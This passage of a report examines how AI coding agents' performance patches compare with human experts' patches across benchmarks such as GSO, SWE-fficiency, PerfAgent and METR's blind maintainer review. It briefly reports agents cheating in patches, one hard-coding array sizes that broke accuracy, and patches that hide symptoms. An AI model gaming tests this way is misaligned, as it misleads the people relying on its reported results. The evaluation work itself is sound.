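| 1.1 rises to 10 | 3.54 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1 of 3 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest wins. It is a poor choice for ratios because it can make each side look better than the other. If an agent's ratios on two tasks are 0.1 and 10, their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so the agent seems about five times as good as the expert. But dividing the expert's speed-ups by the agent's gives 10 and 0.1, which have the same mean, so the expert seems about five times as good as the agent. The geometric mean is 1 either way. It is useful for measuring by what factor the agent is typically ahead or behind.

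An agent scores well on the harmonic mean mostly by avoiding bad misses. Suppose each of the three jobs takes one hour with the expert's patches. With the agent's patches they take 2 hours, 9.1 hours and 0.9 hours, or 12 hours in total. The harmonic mean is 3/12, which is the expert's total time divided by the agent's. It therefore suits questions about computing costs if the jobs would take about equally long with the expert's patches. A company that knows how often it runs each job can add up the actual hours instead.

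The threshold count rewards reliability at the expert's level, and it is the easiest to explain to a manager who wants to know how often an agent's patch would make an expert unnecessary. It scores a ratio of 0.11 the same as 0.94, and 0.96 the same as 10. Ma and Reddi (2026), in *SWE-fficiency*, argue against pass-or-fail scoring because it could count a speed-up of 1.1 as a success when an expert achieved 10. That is a good objection to tests that accept any improvement, but it doesn't apply to GSO, where the same patch would have a ratio of 0.11 and fail.

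These differences affect real rankings. In the later version of the SWE-fficiency paper, GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks, more than any other model, but its overall score was only 0.148. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% and scored 0.225. GPT-5.2 scored lower because it fell further short of the expert on the tasks it didn't win. However large the wins were, the harmonic mean on the remaining tasks must have been between 0.07 and 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.13 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5.

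Publishing the individual ratios lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. If there is room for only two summaries, the threshold count and the harmonic mean make a good pair, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How far the gap has closed

When GSO came out, no model succeeded on as many as 5% of the tasks in one attempt, and GPT-4o succeeded on none. OpenAI's o3 led in the GSO (2025) team's summer update, and in the winter the team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. In the newest scores, from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 is at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, which collects official results for 21 models.

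| Benchmark | Period | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO, Opt@1 | May 2025 | Claude 4.0 | under 5% |
| GSO, Opt@1 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 25% |
| GSO, Opt@1 | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |
| SWE-fficiency, harmonic mean | Earlier version of the paper | GPT-5 | 0.150 |
| SWE-fficiency, harmonic mean | Later version of the paper | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 |
| SWE-fficiency, harmonic mean | June 2026 | MiniMax M3 | 0.348 |

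Claude Opus 4.7's score means 45 successes in 102 tasks. The 95% interval is about 10 points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance, but the rise from under 5% is too large to be. Some of these successes may not be genuine improvements, since the GSO leaderboard also lists a lower, adjusted score for models that cheat in their patches, and it is unclear which score the Stanford page uses.

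The newest SWE-fficiency result is harder to interpret. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency*, a leaderboard page last updated in June 2026, has only one entry, a score of 0.348 for the open-weight model M3. MiniMax, which makes M3, ran the test in Claude Code with one processor core, 2 GB of memory and two hours per task. Ma and colleagues used a different harness, OpenHands, with four virtual cores, 16 GB and three hours. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 and M3's 0.348 therefore reflects the setup as well as the model. If we take the scores at face value and weight each task equally, M3's code took 2.9 times as long to run as the expert's, compared with 4.4 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

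Neither set of results includes models from the autumn of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents have since improved quickly on other programming tasks, so the gap is probably smaller now.

#### What an equally good engineer would score

An engineer exactly as good as the expert would find the better fix on only about half of the tasks, and so would reach 95% of the expert's speed on somewhat more than half. That engineer's score might be lower than this, because GSO kept only changes that produced large gains, and so selected tasks on which the expert had done well. By this measure, the best agents of mid-2026, at 44%, may have been close to parity with the expert rather than a little less than halfway there.

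The harmonic mean has a similar complication because it can be low even when two engineers are equally good. If each beats the other by a factor of two on half of the tasks, the second engineer's ratios to the first are 0.5 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 0.8. If the factor is ten, the harmonic mean is only about 0.2. An overall score of 0.225 could therefore come from an agent that is much worse than the expert or from an equally good agent whose results relative to the expert's vary widely between tasks.

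We could measure what a skilled person scores by giving a second group of engineers the same scripts, repositories and time limits as the agents, then scoring their patches against the merged ones. Even 30 tasks would give a rough estimate. Until someone does this, the trend in the agents' scores is easier to interpret than their distance from 100% or 1.0.

### The expert patch as a yardstick

A merged patch is often not the fastest possible solution, so matching it can be a low standard. One GSO task was to speed up counting frames in image files. The human developer added a simple check, while the agent, running o4-mini, rewrote the code to read only the essential information about each frame instead of decompressing the whole frame. This changed the running time from quadratic to linear in the number of frames.

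An agent can beat the expert's time without doing better work. In a SWE-fficiency task from the plotting library matplotlib, the expert made rotations 1.9 times as fast by simplifying the arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made them 2.4 times as fast by saving the last rotation and reusing it whenever the next angle was the same. Its speed-up was 1.29 times the expert's, but only the expert's change helps a program that rotates each object by a different angle.

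The workload matters because experts often optimise for particular cases. Ma and colleagues point to a NumPy change that made operations faster on small arrays but somewhat slower on large ones, and a pandas change that slowed operations on short tables to fix a problem with long ones. The maintainers accepted both because those were the cases users needed. If a benchmark timed the NumPy change on large arrays, the expert's patch would look poor and almost any agent's patch would beat it.

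Choosing a good workload is difficult. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads from the code alone, 47% of the workloads showed no significant gain from the expert's patch. The researchers' own workloads showed a larger gain than the model's in 76% of cases. A stronger model with access to the developers' discussions would probably do better. A language model also wrote GSO's tests, but GSO's builders discarded changes that didn't show a clear gain on them.

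Besides knowing the library well, the people who write such patches often have other advantages over the agent. They can discuss a change with other maintainers before it is final and choose which problem to work on. Ma and colleagues found that many performance changes had no earlier bug report, which suggests that an engineer noticed an opportunity. The benchmarks include only the changes that worked, while an agent has to attempt every task it is given. A skilled engineer who was new to the library and had three hours might also fail to match many of these patches.

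On the other hand, the agent doesn't have to do the first part of the job. Someone has already noticed that an operation is slow and judged it worth improving, and the researchers have isolated it in a script of about 25 lines on average. An engineer with a slow nightly report starts with the whole program, and may have to work out which customers' data cause the delay before a profiler is useful. The scores don't measure whether an agent could do that.

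For some code, an evaluator can also compare the agent's result with the limits of the hardware. MiniMax had M3 spend about 24 hours optimising a matrix multiplication routine for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The first version of the routine reached 7.6% of the chip's peak speed, and the best reached 71.3%. This comparison shows how much room for improvement is left, even if no expert has tried the task. It works for matrix multiplication because the number of operations and the chip's maximum speed are both known. For most functions in a library like pandas, nobody knows the fastest possible time, so an expert's patch remains the most practical reference.

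## Finding where the agent missed the better fix

A low speed-up ratio shows that the agent fell short of the expert, but not why. The agent may have worked on the wrong part of the program, or it may have chosen the right part and made too weak a change. A profiler might fix the first problem, while the second might need a better model. To tell which problem occurred, an evaluator compares the files and functions that the agent and the expert edited, profiles both versions, works out which functions produced the expert's gain, and reads the record of the agent's actions.

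### Amdahl's law and the choice of target

Suppose function A takes 80% of a program's running time, function B takes 15% and the rest takes 5%. An agent makes B ten times as fast. The program now takes 0.80 + 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.865 of its old time, a speed-up of 1.16. An expert instead makes A only three times as fast. The program then takes 0.267 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.467 of its old time, a speed-up of 2.14.

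The agent's patch passes every test and contains a tenfold improvement, so it looks like good progress. Its speed-up ratio is 0.54.

The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a part takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* gets, the result stays below 1/(1 − *p*). That limit is 1.18 for B and 5 for A. Making A 1.24 times as fast would help more than eliminating B's running time.

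As a quick first check on a disappointing patch, an evaluator can calculate the ceiling, 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original running time spent in the functions the agent edited, including the functions they call. If the ceiling is lower than the expert's speed-up, as it is here, the agent could not have matched the expert by improving those functions alone. If it is higher, the agent may have chosen the right functions, and the evaluator has to examine the change itself.

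Each fix changes the shares of running time, and an engineer who profiles only once can miss the shift. Once A is three times as fast, it takes 57% of the remaining time and B takes 32%. The agent's improvement to B would now speed up the program by a further factor of 1.41, for a total speedup of 3.0 from both fixes.

Fixing one part of a program often changes the time spent in other parts, though Amdahl's law assumes it doesn't. If A runs a thousand times when once would be enough, the best edit may be in the function that calls it.

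### Dividing the expert's gain among functions

Profilers usually report both the time spent in a function's own code and its total time, which includes the functions it calls. SWE-fficiency (Ma et al.) profiled workloads before and after each patch, the expert's and the agent's, and counted the drop in a function's total time as its gain.

Adding up these gains would count some of them twice. If function A calls a helper function H and the expert saves 50 seconds in H, A's total time also falls by 50 seconds, even though A's own code hasn't changed. To find where a patch took effect, Ma and colleagues start with the functions furthest down the chain of calls and skip any function that calls one they have already chosen. They also ignore gains smaller than 2% of the expert's overall gain, since those could be noise.

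They then calculate how much of the expert's gain lies in functions that the agent also improved. The rest lies either in files where the agent improved nothing or in the right files but in other functions. If A and B above are in the same file, the agent chose the right file and still missed all of the expert's gain.

The agent and the expert modified the same files over 55% of the time, but more than 68% of the expert's gain came from functions the agent never edited. Depending on the system, 37–48% of the gain came from files the agent didn't edit, and 27–33% came from unedited functions in files it did edit.

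These results describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025. They cover only the patches that passed the tests and made the workload faster, roughly 190 to 250 of the 498 tasks for each system. We can't infer from them how current models choose their targets, or why other patches failed.

The figure for functions is probably also too high. In Ma and colleagues' formula as written, the expert's total includes both A and H if they are in the same file, but the agent gets credit only for the deeper one. In the example with H, the expert's total would be 100 seconds, and an exact copy of the expert's patch would get credit for only 50. An exact copy would get full credit at the level of files, so the 37–48% figure is safer to quote. Anyone who adopts this method should first check that the expert's patch scores 100% against itself.

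In one case from pandas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sensible-looking edit that missed most of the gain. It sped up a function in a different file from the expert's and further down the chain of calls. The expert worked closer to the workload's starting point, where a change could save more of the total time. On average, though, agents made their improvements higher in the chain than experts did, at 3.8 to 4.3 calls below the workload compared with 4.5 to 4.9. A profile is therefore a better guide to where to look than a standing instruction to look higher or lower.

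### Reading the agent's record

Profiles show where the gain was available, but not whether the agent had identified it. To find out, the evaluator needs the record of the agent's commands, edits and messages. This record usually points to one of three explanations for the miss, and Shetty and colleagues give an example of each from GSO.

In the first case, the agent never found the real cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up a NumPy function that counts substrings by running the work in parallel. It overlooked the overhead of starting extra processes, which made the code slower. After several failures, it concluded that NumPy's string operations were already highly optimised and kept the original code.

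In the second, o4-mini had to speed up a NumPy subtraction function whose slow part is written in C. It scrolled through the C files, which were the right place for the fix, but decided against changing them and overrode the function in Python instead.

The third is a failed attempt at the right kind of change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited low-level code in the image library Pillow, but got the memory addresses wrong and crashed the program.

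An agent's stated reasons are only weak evidence of why it acted, and a reader who knows the expert's fix may see hints of it everywhere. Rerunning the agent with one thing changed helps test any explanation the reader comes up with.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | Rerun to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never examined the function behind most of the gain | It did not find the bottleneck | Supply a profile |
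| It read the function but edited something else | It dismissed the better fix | Supply the expert's plan |
| It edited the function but broke it or gained little | It could not carry out the change | Supply the plan and a larger budget |
| It stopped after a small gain with budget left | It settled too early | Return the measured speed-up and ask for more |
| It reached the limit while still improving the code | The budget was too small | Double the budget |

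Shetty and colleagues used a language model to help classify failures by o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working at the wrong level of the code, such as in Python when the slow part was in C, contributed to 25–30% of failures. o4-mini avoided C and C++ files in 40% of the cases where the expert had changed them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unnecessary C changes in 9.2% of cases. o4-mini also made only trivial edits in nearly 30% of its attempts. One attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet only added a compiler optimisation setting to a project that already used optimised builds.

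Both models are old now, so the percentages are out of date, but the categories are still a useful checklist. The GSO team noted in its winter 2025 update that earlier models often "patched symptoms" or committed too early to one path, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to explore more.

### When the agent aims at the right target

Agents can also choose the right target but fail to make the code fast enough. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured target choice and speed separately on 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. A patch was fast enough if its result was at most 5% worse than the expert's. A language model compared the agent's patch with the expert's and judged whether the agent had chosen the right target.

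| Project | Agent (model) | Right target, fast enough | Right target, too slow or broken | Wrong target, fast enough | Wrong target, too slow or broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 18 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| vLLM | Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| vLLM | TRAE (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 11 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| vLLM | TRAE (GPT-5) | 7 | 27 | 1 | 4 |
| SGLang | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
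| SGLang | Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang | TRAE (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang | TRAE (GPT-5) | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 216 attempts, 116 were too slow or broken, and 98 of those had aimed at the right target. This seems to contradict the results from SWE-fficiency, but the agents had an easier search here because the task description told them which bottleneck to address, and an edit anywhere in the same module counted as the right target. The judge was also a single language model, and nobody had checked its verdicts against human ones. The counts still suggest that agents often fail even when they are told which bottleneck to address.

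The 15 attempts in the "wrong target, fast enough" column would have counted as successes if Nangia and colleagues had measured only speed. One sped up a model by hard-coding some array sizes, which reduced its accuracy on a test from 32% to 0%. But an edit that differs from the expert's may also be good. On vLLM, Claude Code seldom used the expert's technique and still succeeded most often.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right target and succeeded on 46% of the vLLM tasks in Claude Code and 28% in TRAE. On SGLang, it did so on 27% of the tasks in Claude Code and 80% in TRAE. The SGLang percentages are rough because there were only 15 tasks, but the gap between them is large enough that it is hard to attribute the failures to the model alone.

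*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble in somewhat newer models on 102 tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. The task descriptions name the function to optimise, so most of the search is already done. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash produced correct patches much more often when they could explore the repository and revise their work than when they had to write a patch in one go, but their code didn't get correspondingly faster. However, the agents had at most 50 steps and could not see the performance tests, so they had to write their own to check whether a change had helped.

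The most direct test is to describe the better fix to the agent. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini plans written from the experts' patches, with the strategy and the changes needed in each file. Even with these plans, o4-mini matched the expert on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt, so finding the fix was not the main obstacle for that model.

The same pattern appears in work unrelated to speed. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes agents that found the right files in Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, but often failed to connect the changes across them. Some fixes made sense locally but were wrong for the system as a whole.

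### Which kinds of fix agents miss

A large collection of expert patches can show whether agents' misses follow a pattern. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 957 bottlenecks from 70 scientific Python projects. Each task has an average of about 265 workloads, which the projects' developers maintain to track performance. Running so many workloads shows when a patch speeds up one operation but slows down others.

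For each workload, the *advantage* is the agent's speed-up minus the expert's. If the expert makes a workload 2.0 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.5 times as fast, the advantage is −0.5. A copy of the expert's patch scores 0, and a positive score means the agent did better.

Sehgal and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 Coder on 108 of the tasks, in seven combinations of model and harness. All seven had a negative overall advantage, from −0.011 to −0.050. These gaps are larger than they look, since the experts' own average speed-up was only 1.10. That speed-up is probably low because a typical change affects just a few of a task's workloads. The sign of the overall advantage is safer to interpret than its size, because the paper describes it as a geometric mean of the differences, which is undefined when some of them are negative.

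The results by type of fix are more informative:

- Where the expert ran work in parallel, all seven combinations did slightly better than the expert, by 0.007 to 0.015.
- Where the expert processed items in batches, all seven did better by 0.028 to 0.051.
- Where the expert moved work into lower-level code, such as C extensions or operations on whole arrays, all seven did worse, by 0.18 to 0.72.

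Engineers can often use standard techniques to parallelize or batch a loop without leaving Python. Moving the work into compiled code requires knowing what that code can do, and sometimes extending it. This may be why agents do so much worse on tasks that need it, although a language model assigned the categories and some of them may contain few tasks.

Agents were also weaker on obscure projects, but they did not improve steadily with a project's popularity. Six of the seven combinations trailed the expert in the least popular fifth of repositories, which had 133 to 202 stars on GitHub. All seven trailed by more, on average, in the second most popular fifth, which had 6,371 to 10,343 stars. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that the easy improvements there may already be gone. With 108 tasks in total, a few hard ones could also explain the larger gap. Unfamiliarity with a project is therefore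 at most a partial explanation for the agents' weakness. The models also showed no consistent drop on tasks created after their training data ended, so remembering the experts' fixes probably did not help them much.

### How much of the gap is missing procedure

A performance engineer profiles the program, changes the slowest part, runs the tests, and profiles again. An agent that skips these steps may know enough to match the expert but never use that knowledge. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PerfAgent* by building the steps into the harness.

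PerfAgent first runs a profiler that covers compiled code as well as Python, and gives the agent a short summary of where the program spends its time. When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the project and runs the tests the change could affect. If they pass, it profiles the new version and prompts the agent to continue. The agent can submit up to five times, and the fastest correct patch counts.

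One GSO task, speeding up text replacement in NumPy arrays, shows why this helps. About 80% of the running time went on creating an object for each string in C code, which Python's built-in profiler doesn't show. GPT-5.1's first two patches added shortcuts to the existing code and made the workload 1.40 and then 2.36 times as fast. The new profiles still showed the cost of creating objects, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine, which raised the speed-up to 5.56 times. The next profile showed that the routine repeatedly measured string lengths, and removing this raised the speed-up to 5.87 times. The fifth attempt was slightly slower, so PerfAgent kept the fourth. Without this feedback, the same model in the OpenHands harness stopped at its first shortcut.

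Deng and colleagues also ran versions with some steps missing. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached at least 95% of the expert's speed-up, excluding patches that a detector flagged as cheating. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency.

| Set-up | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one attempt | 19.6 | 26 |
| OpenHands, best of five attempts | 26.5 | 68 |
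| Instructions on profiling in the prompt | 16.7 | 44 |
| Repeated submissions with timings | 29.4 | 46 |
| Repeated submissions with timings and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Repeated submissions with timings and profiles | 34.4 | 57 |
| Full PerfAgent | 39.2 | 74 |

Procedure made a large difference. On GSO, PerfAgent matched the expert on 27 tasks where OpenHands did not, and the reverse happened on 7. Extra attempts alone don't explain this, because the best-of-five runs scored lower at more than twice the cost per task, even though the final, hidden tests picked the winner. PerfAgent's different base harness is also unlikely to be the reason, because that harness scored lower than OpenHands on GSO when only profiling instructions were added to its prompt.

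How much of the gap this closes depends on what score counts as parity. If an equally good engineer would score somewhat over 50% on GSO, the rise from 19.6% to 39.2% closes more than half of it. GSO is a better guide than SWE-fficiency-Lite to whether the improvements carry over to other inputs, because its tests are hidden. The 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite looks better than parity, but the agent could time its code on the exact workload that decides the score.

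#### Is a missing procedure a capability gap?

The agents had a command line and could have profiled the code themselves, as an expert would without being told. This failure is a real shortcoming for someone who wants to hand over a slow program and leave the agent to work alone, but someone who builds the harness can fix it fairly easily. A report on a gap should therefore give one score for the agent in its usual harness and another with the profiling loop added.

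The loop's benefit still depends on how well the model can use it. With the open-weight model Kimi K2, PerfAgent's score rose from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite but only from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO, a gain of two tasks. Deng and colleagues found that open models struggled to identify the relevant parts of a profile and to implement the optimisations it suggested.

GPT-5.1 is from November 2025, and newer models may do more of this unprompted. Before Deng and colleagues removed the flagged patches, GPT-5.1 with PerfAgent scored 44.1% on GSO, the same as Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-2026. The loop would probably help a model like Opus 4.7 less, but testing that would take a new run.

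### Weighing the other explanations

#### Stopping early

When agents fell short of the expert on SWE-fficiency, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. Ma and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, meaning that the agent accepts the first measurable gain instead of searching for a larger one. Shetty and colleagues also saw agents stop early on GSO, where three quarters of runs with a limit of 200 or more steps ended before step 100.

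In the repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, by contrast, agents wrote more in failed attempts than in successful ones. A likely reason is that an agent keeps working when it sees that a bug remains, but it can't tell from a 20% speedup that the program could be five times as fast.

Agents produce better patches when pushed past this point. In PerfAgent's GSO runs, the average speed-up rose from 2.5× at the first submission to 6.4× at the fifth. Repeated submissions with only timings as feedback raised the share of expert-level patches from 19.6% to 29.4%, about half of PerfAgent's total improvement. Stopping early therefore probably explains a good part of GPT-5.1's shortfall.

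Newer models also seem to stop too soon. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a summary when it finished, then started a new session from its code and summary. They used GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and tested all four combinations of first and second agent on each of two tasks. The second session improved the result in all eight cases, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. In four of those cases, the same model and harness ran both sessions.

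This was a small pilot, and results vary a lot between runs. On one of the two tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's first sessions reached speed-ups of 1.65 and 2.39, while the same model and harness had reached 23.2 in the main experiment. Unless the set-up changed, luck in the first session affects the result more than adding a second session does.

#### Limited budget

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports that agents given a larger allowance of labels used more labels but a smaller share of their allowance. An evaluator can check for this by recording how much of each budget the agent had left when it stopped.

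Budget starts to matter once a harness keeps the agent working. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, most PerfAgent runs used up their $5 budget within one or two submissions. Doubling the budget to $10 let many more runs continue but raised the share of expert-level patches only from 74% to 77%. For this model, budget was a minor constraint compared with the lack of a profile.

#### Avoiding risky edits

The best optimisations often change core code that many other functions rely on, so an agent might avoid them because they could break something. That could explain why o4-mini moved away from NumPy's C files, but so could a lack of skill in C.

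Comparing versions of PerfAgent gives a better clue. When Deng and colleagues added test results to the timings, the share of correct patches on GSO rose from 91% to 96%, but the share that reached the expert's level fell from 29.4% to 20.6%. When they added profiles as well, the share at the expert's level rose to 39.2%. Perhaps agents without a profile respond to test failures by choosing safer changes, while a profile gives them a reason to attempt a harder one. The fall was nine tasks in a single set of runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

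Human experts seem more willing than agents to accept worse performance in one place for better performance elsewhere. In FormulaCode, the experts' patches considerably slowed the worst-affected workloads but still had the best overall speed-up. An agent that treats every slowdown as a mistake would reject some of those patches.

#### Lower-level languages

With ten attempts per task, o4-mini matched the expert on 21.4% of the GSO tasks where the expert changed only Python, and on 4.0% of the rest. Compiled code is harder to profile, takes longer to rebuild and gives less useful information when it crashes, so weaker skill in compiled languages may not be the only reason for the gap.

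PerfAgent removes some of those obstacles by providing a suitable profile and rebuilding the project after each submission. With it, GPT-5.1's score rose from 31.0% to 50.0% on the Python tasks and from 11.7% to 31.7% on the others. The agent also edited lower-level code more often, on 48% of tasks instead of 31%. But the gap between the two groups of tasks barely narrowed, from 19.3 points to 18.3.

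That remaining difference is the best candidate for a true lack of ability, at least in GPT-5.1. To test this, an evaluator could give the agent a profile and the expert's plan for each lower-level task, with enough budget to rebuild the code many times. If the agent still fails, difficulty finding the bottleneck or choosing a fix can't explain the failure.

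## Judging quality that tests do not check

The measurements so far count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. A maintainer would have to keep working with the code after merging it, and may reject the same patch for reasons that no test covers.

One reason maintainers reject a change is that it doesn't fit the project's existing design. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch in which GitHub's Copilot agent tried to speed up the version-control program GitButler by adding a service that stored users' names and email addresses to avoid repeated lookups. The maintainer closed the patch within 90 minutes because the project already had a caching system.

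A patch can also hide a symptom. Another Copilot patch reportedly cut a program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some imports until the first command. But that command runs in every session, so the patch only moved the delay.

Some faults do no harm until somebody changes the code again. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to send all of a C++ program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is correct, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there.

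Many other faults are routine, such as missing tests or documentation, formatting that breaks the project's rules, and edits to files unrelated to the request.

### Running a blind maintainer review

The obvious way to find these faults is to ask maintainers whether they would accept the patch. Their ordinary decisions on GitHub are a poor guide to quality because they also depend on who submitted the patch. Qi and colleagues found an example in crewAI, a framework for building agents, where Cognition's agent Devin submitted a fix that deleted two lines. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer submitted the same deletion. Another contributor approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

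A blind review removes most of this effect. The procedure below follows METR (2026), with additions in steps 5 to 7.

1. Choose issues that the projects have already resolved. Collect the agents' patches and the human patches that the maintainers merged. Remove signatures and leftover debugging files, and put each patch in a private copy of the repository as it stood before the fix.

2. Mix the patches and hide who wrote them. Put patches for the same issue in separate batches, so that reviewers judge each one on its own. They can know that some patches came from people, but not which.

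3. Tell reviewers which checks have already run and what they should require. METR's maintainers knew that the patches had passed tests, and ignored missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

4. Ask for a decision to accept or request changes, the main reason for it, and how far the patch is from being acceptable.

5. Add some patches with known faults, to measure how often reviewers accept bad work.

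6. Have two maintainers review some of the same patches independently, and report how often they agree.

7. At the end, ask reviewers to guess who wrote each patch. If they usually guess correctly, the review wasn't really blind.

Two reviewers who reject most patches will often agree by chance, so raw agreement can overstate how well their judgments match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the share of patches on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*). Suppose each reviewer accepts 40% of the patches and they agree on 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, so kappa is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58.

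#### Why the human patches matter

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, we can't tell whether they rejected the rest because of the agent's work or their own standards. Having the same maintainers review human patches that the projects had already merged provides a baseline. If they accept 98% of the human patches, the agent is far behind, but if they accept only 36%, it is about level.

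METR divides the agent's acceptance rate by the human rate, so an agent rate of 34% and a human rate of 68% give 50%. This calculation assumes that the rejected human patches were all good, that reviewers reject good agent patches equally often, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good agent patches would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41% instead of 50%. Including patches with known faults helps to measure how often reviewers accept bad ones.

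### How many passing patches maintainers accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early comparison of test results with a fuller review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests the human authors had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The staff estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average. The original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so even the rejected patches could have saved time. But the staff did not maintain these projects, and four patches are far too few to give a reliable rate.

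The 2026 study was larger and used project maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing that these were the merged versions.

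Reviewers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human patches and, depending on the model, roughly a third to a half of the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. After adjusting for the human rate, METR estimates that about half of the passing agent patches would not be merged. Models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% rate is based on only 47 human patches and has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 24% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 35%, but this uncertainty alone means it could be anywhere from about 30% to 44%.

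Fussy maintainers don't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

#### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to solve the issue. The last reason is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the benchmark, because the tests are supposed to catch patches that don't solve the issue.

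The reasons patches fell short varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, though many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

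Across these releases, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

#### Limits of the study

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, and the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches. We therefore can't tell whether a larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer, or how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch.

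Hiding authorship may not have fully worked, since a maintainer might remember a merged patch or recognise an AI's style. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But reviewing several patches for the same issue did not make them noticeably stricter or more lenient.

The comparison also favored the human patches because most developers revise their work after comments, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates are out of date, but the reason for checking them against human patches still holds.

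### Performance fixes in real projects

Qi and colleagues studied speed improvements that agents submitted to projects that hadn't volunteered for an experiment. They collected 1,262 of these fixes by six agents in 582 public repositories, up to October 2025. Of the 1,105 that had been merged or closed, 57% were merged. Reviewers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%.

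#### What predicts acceptance

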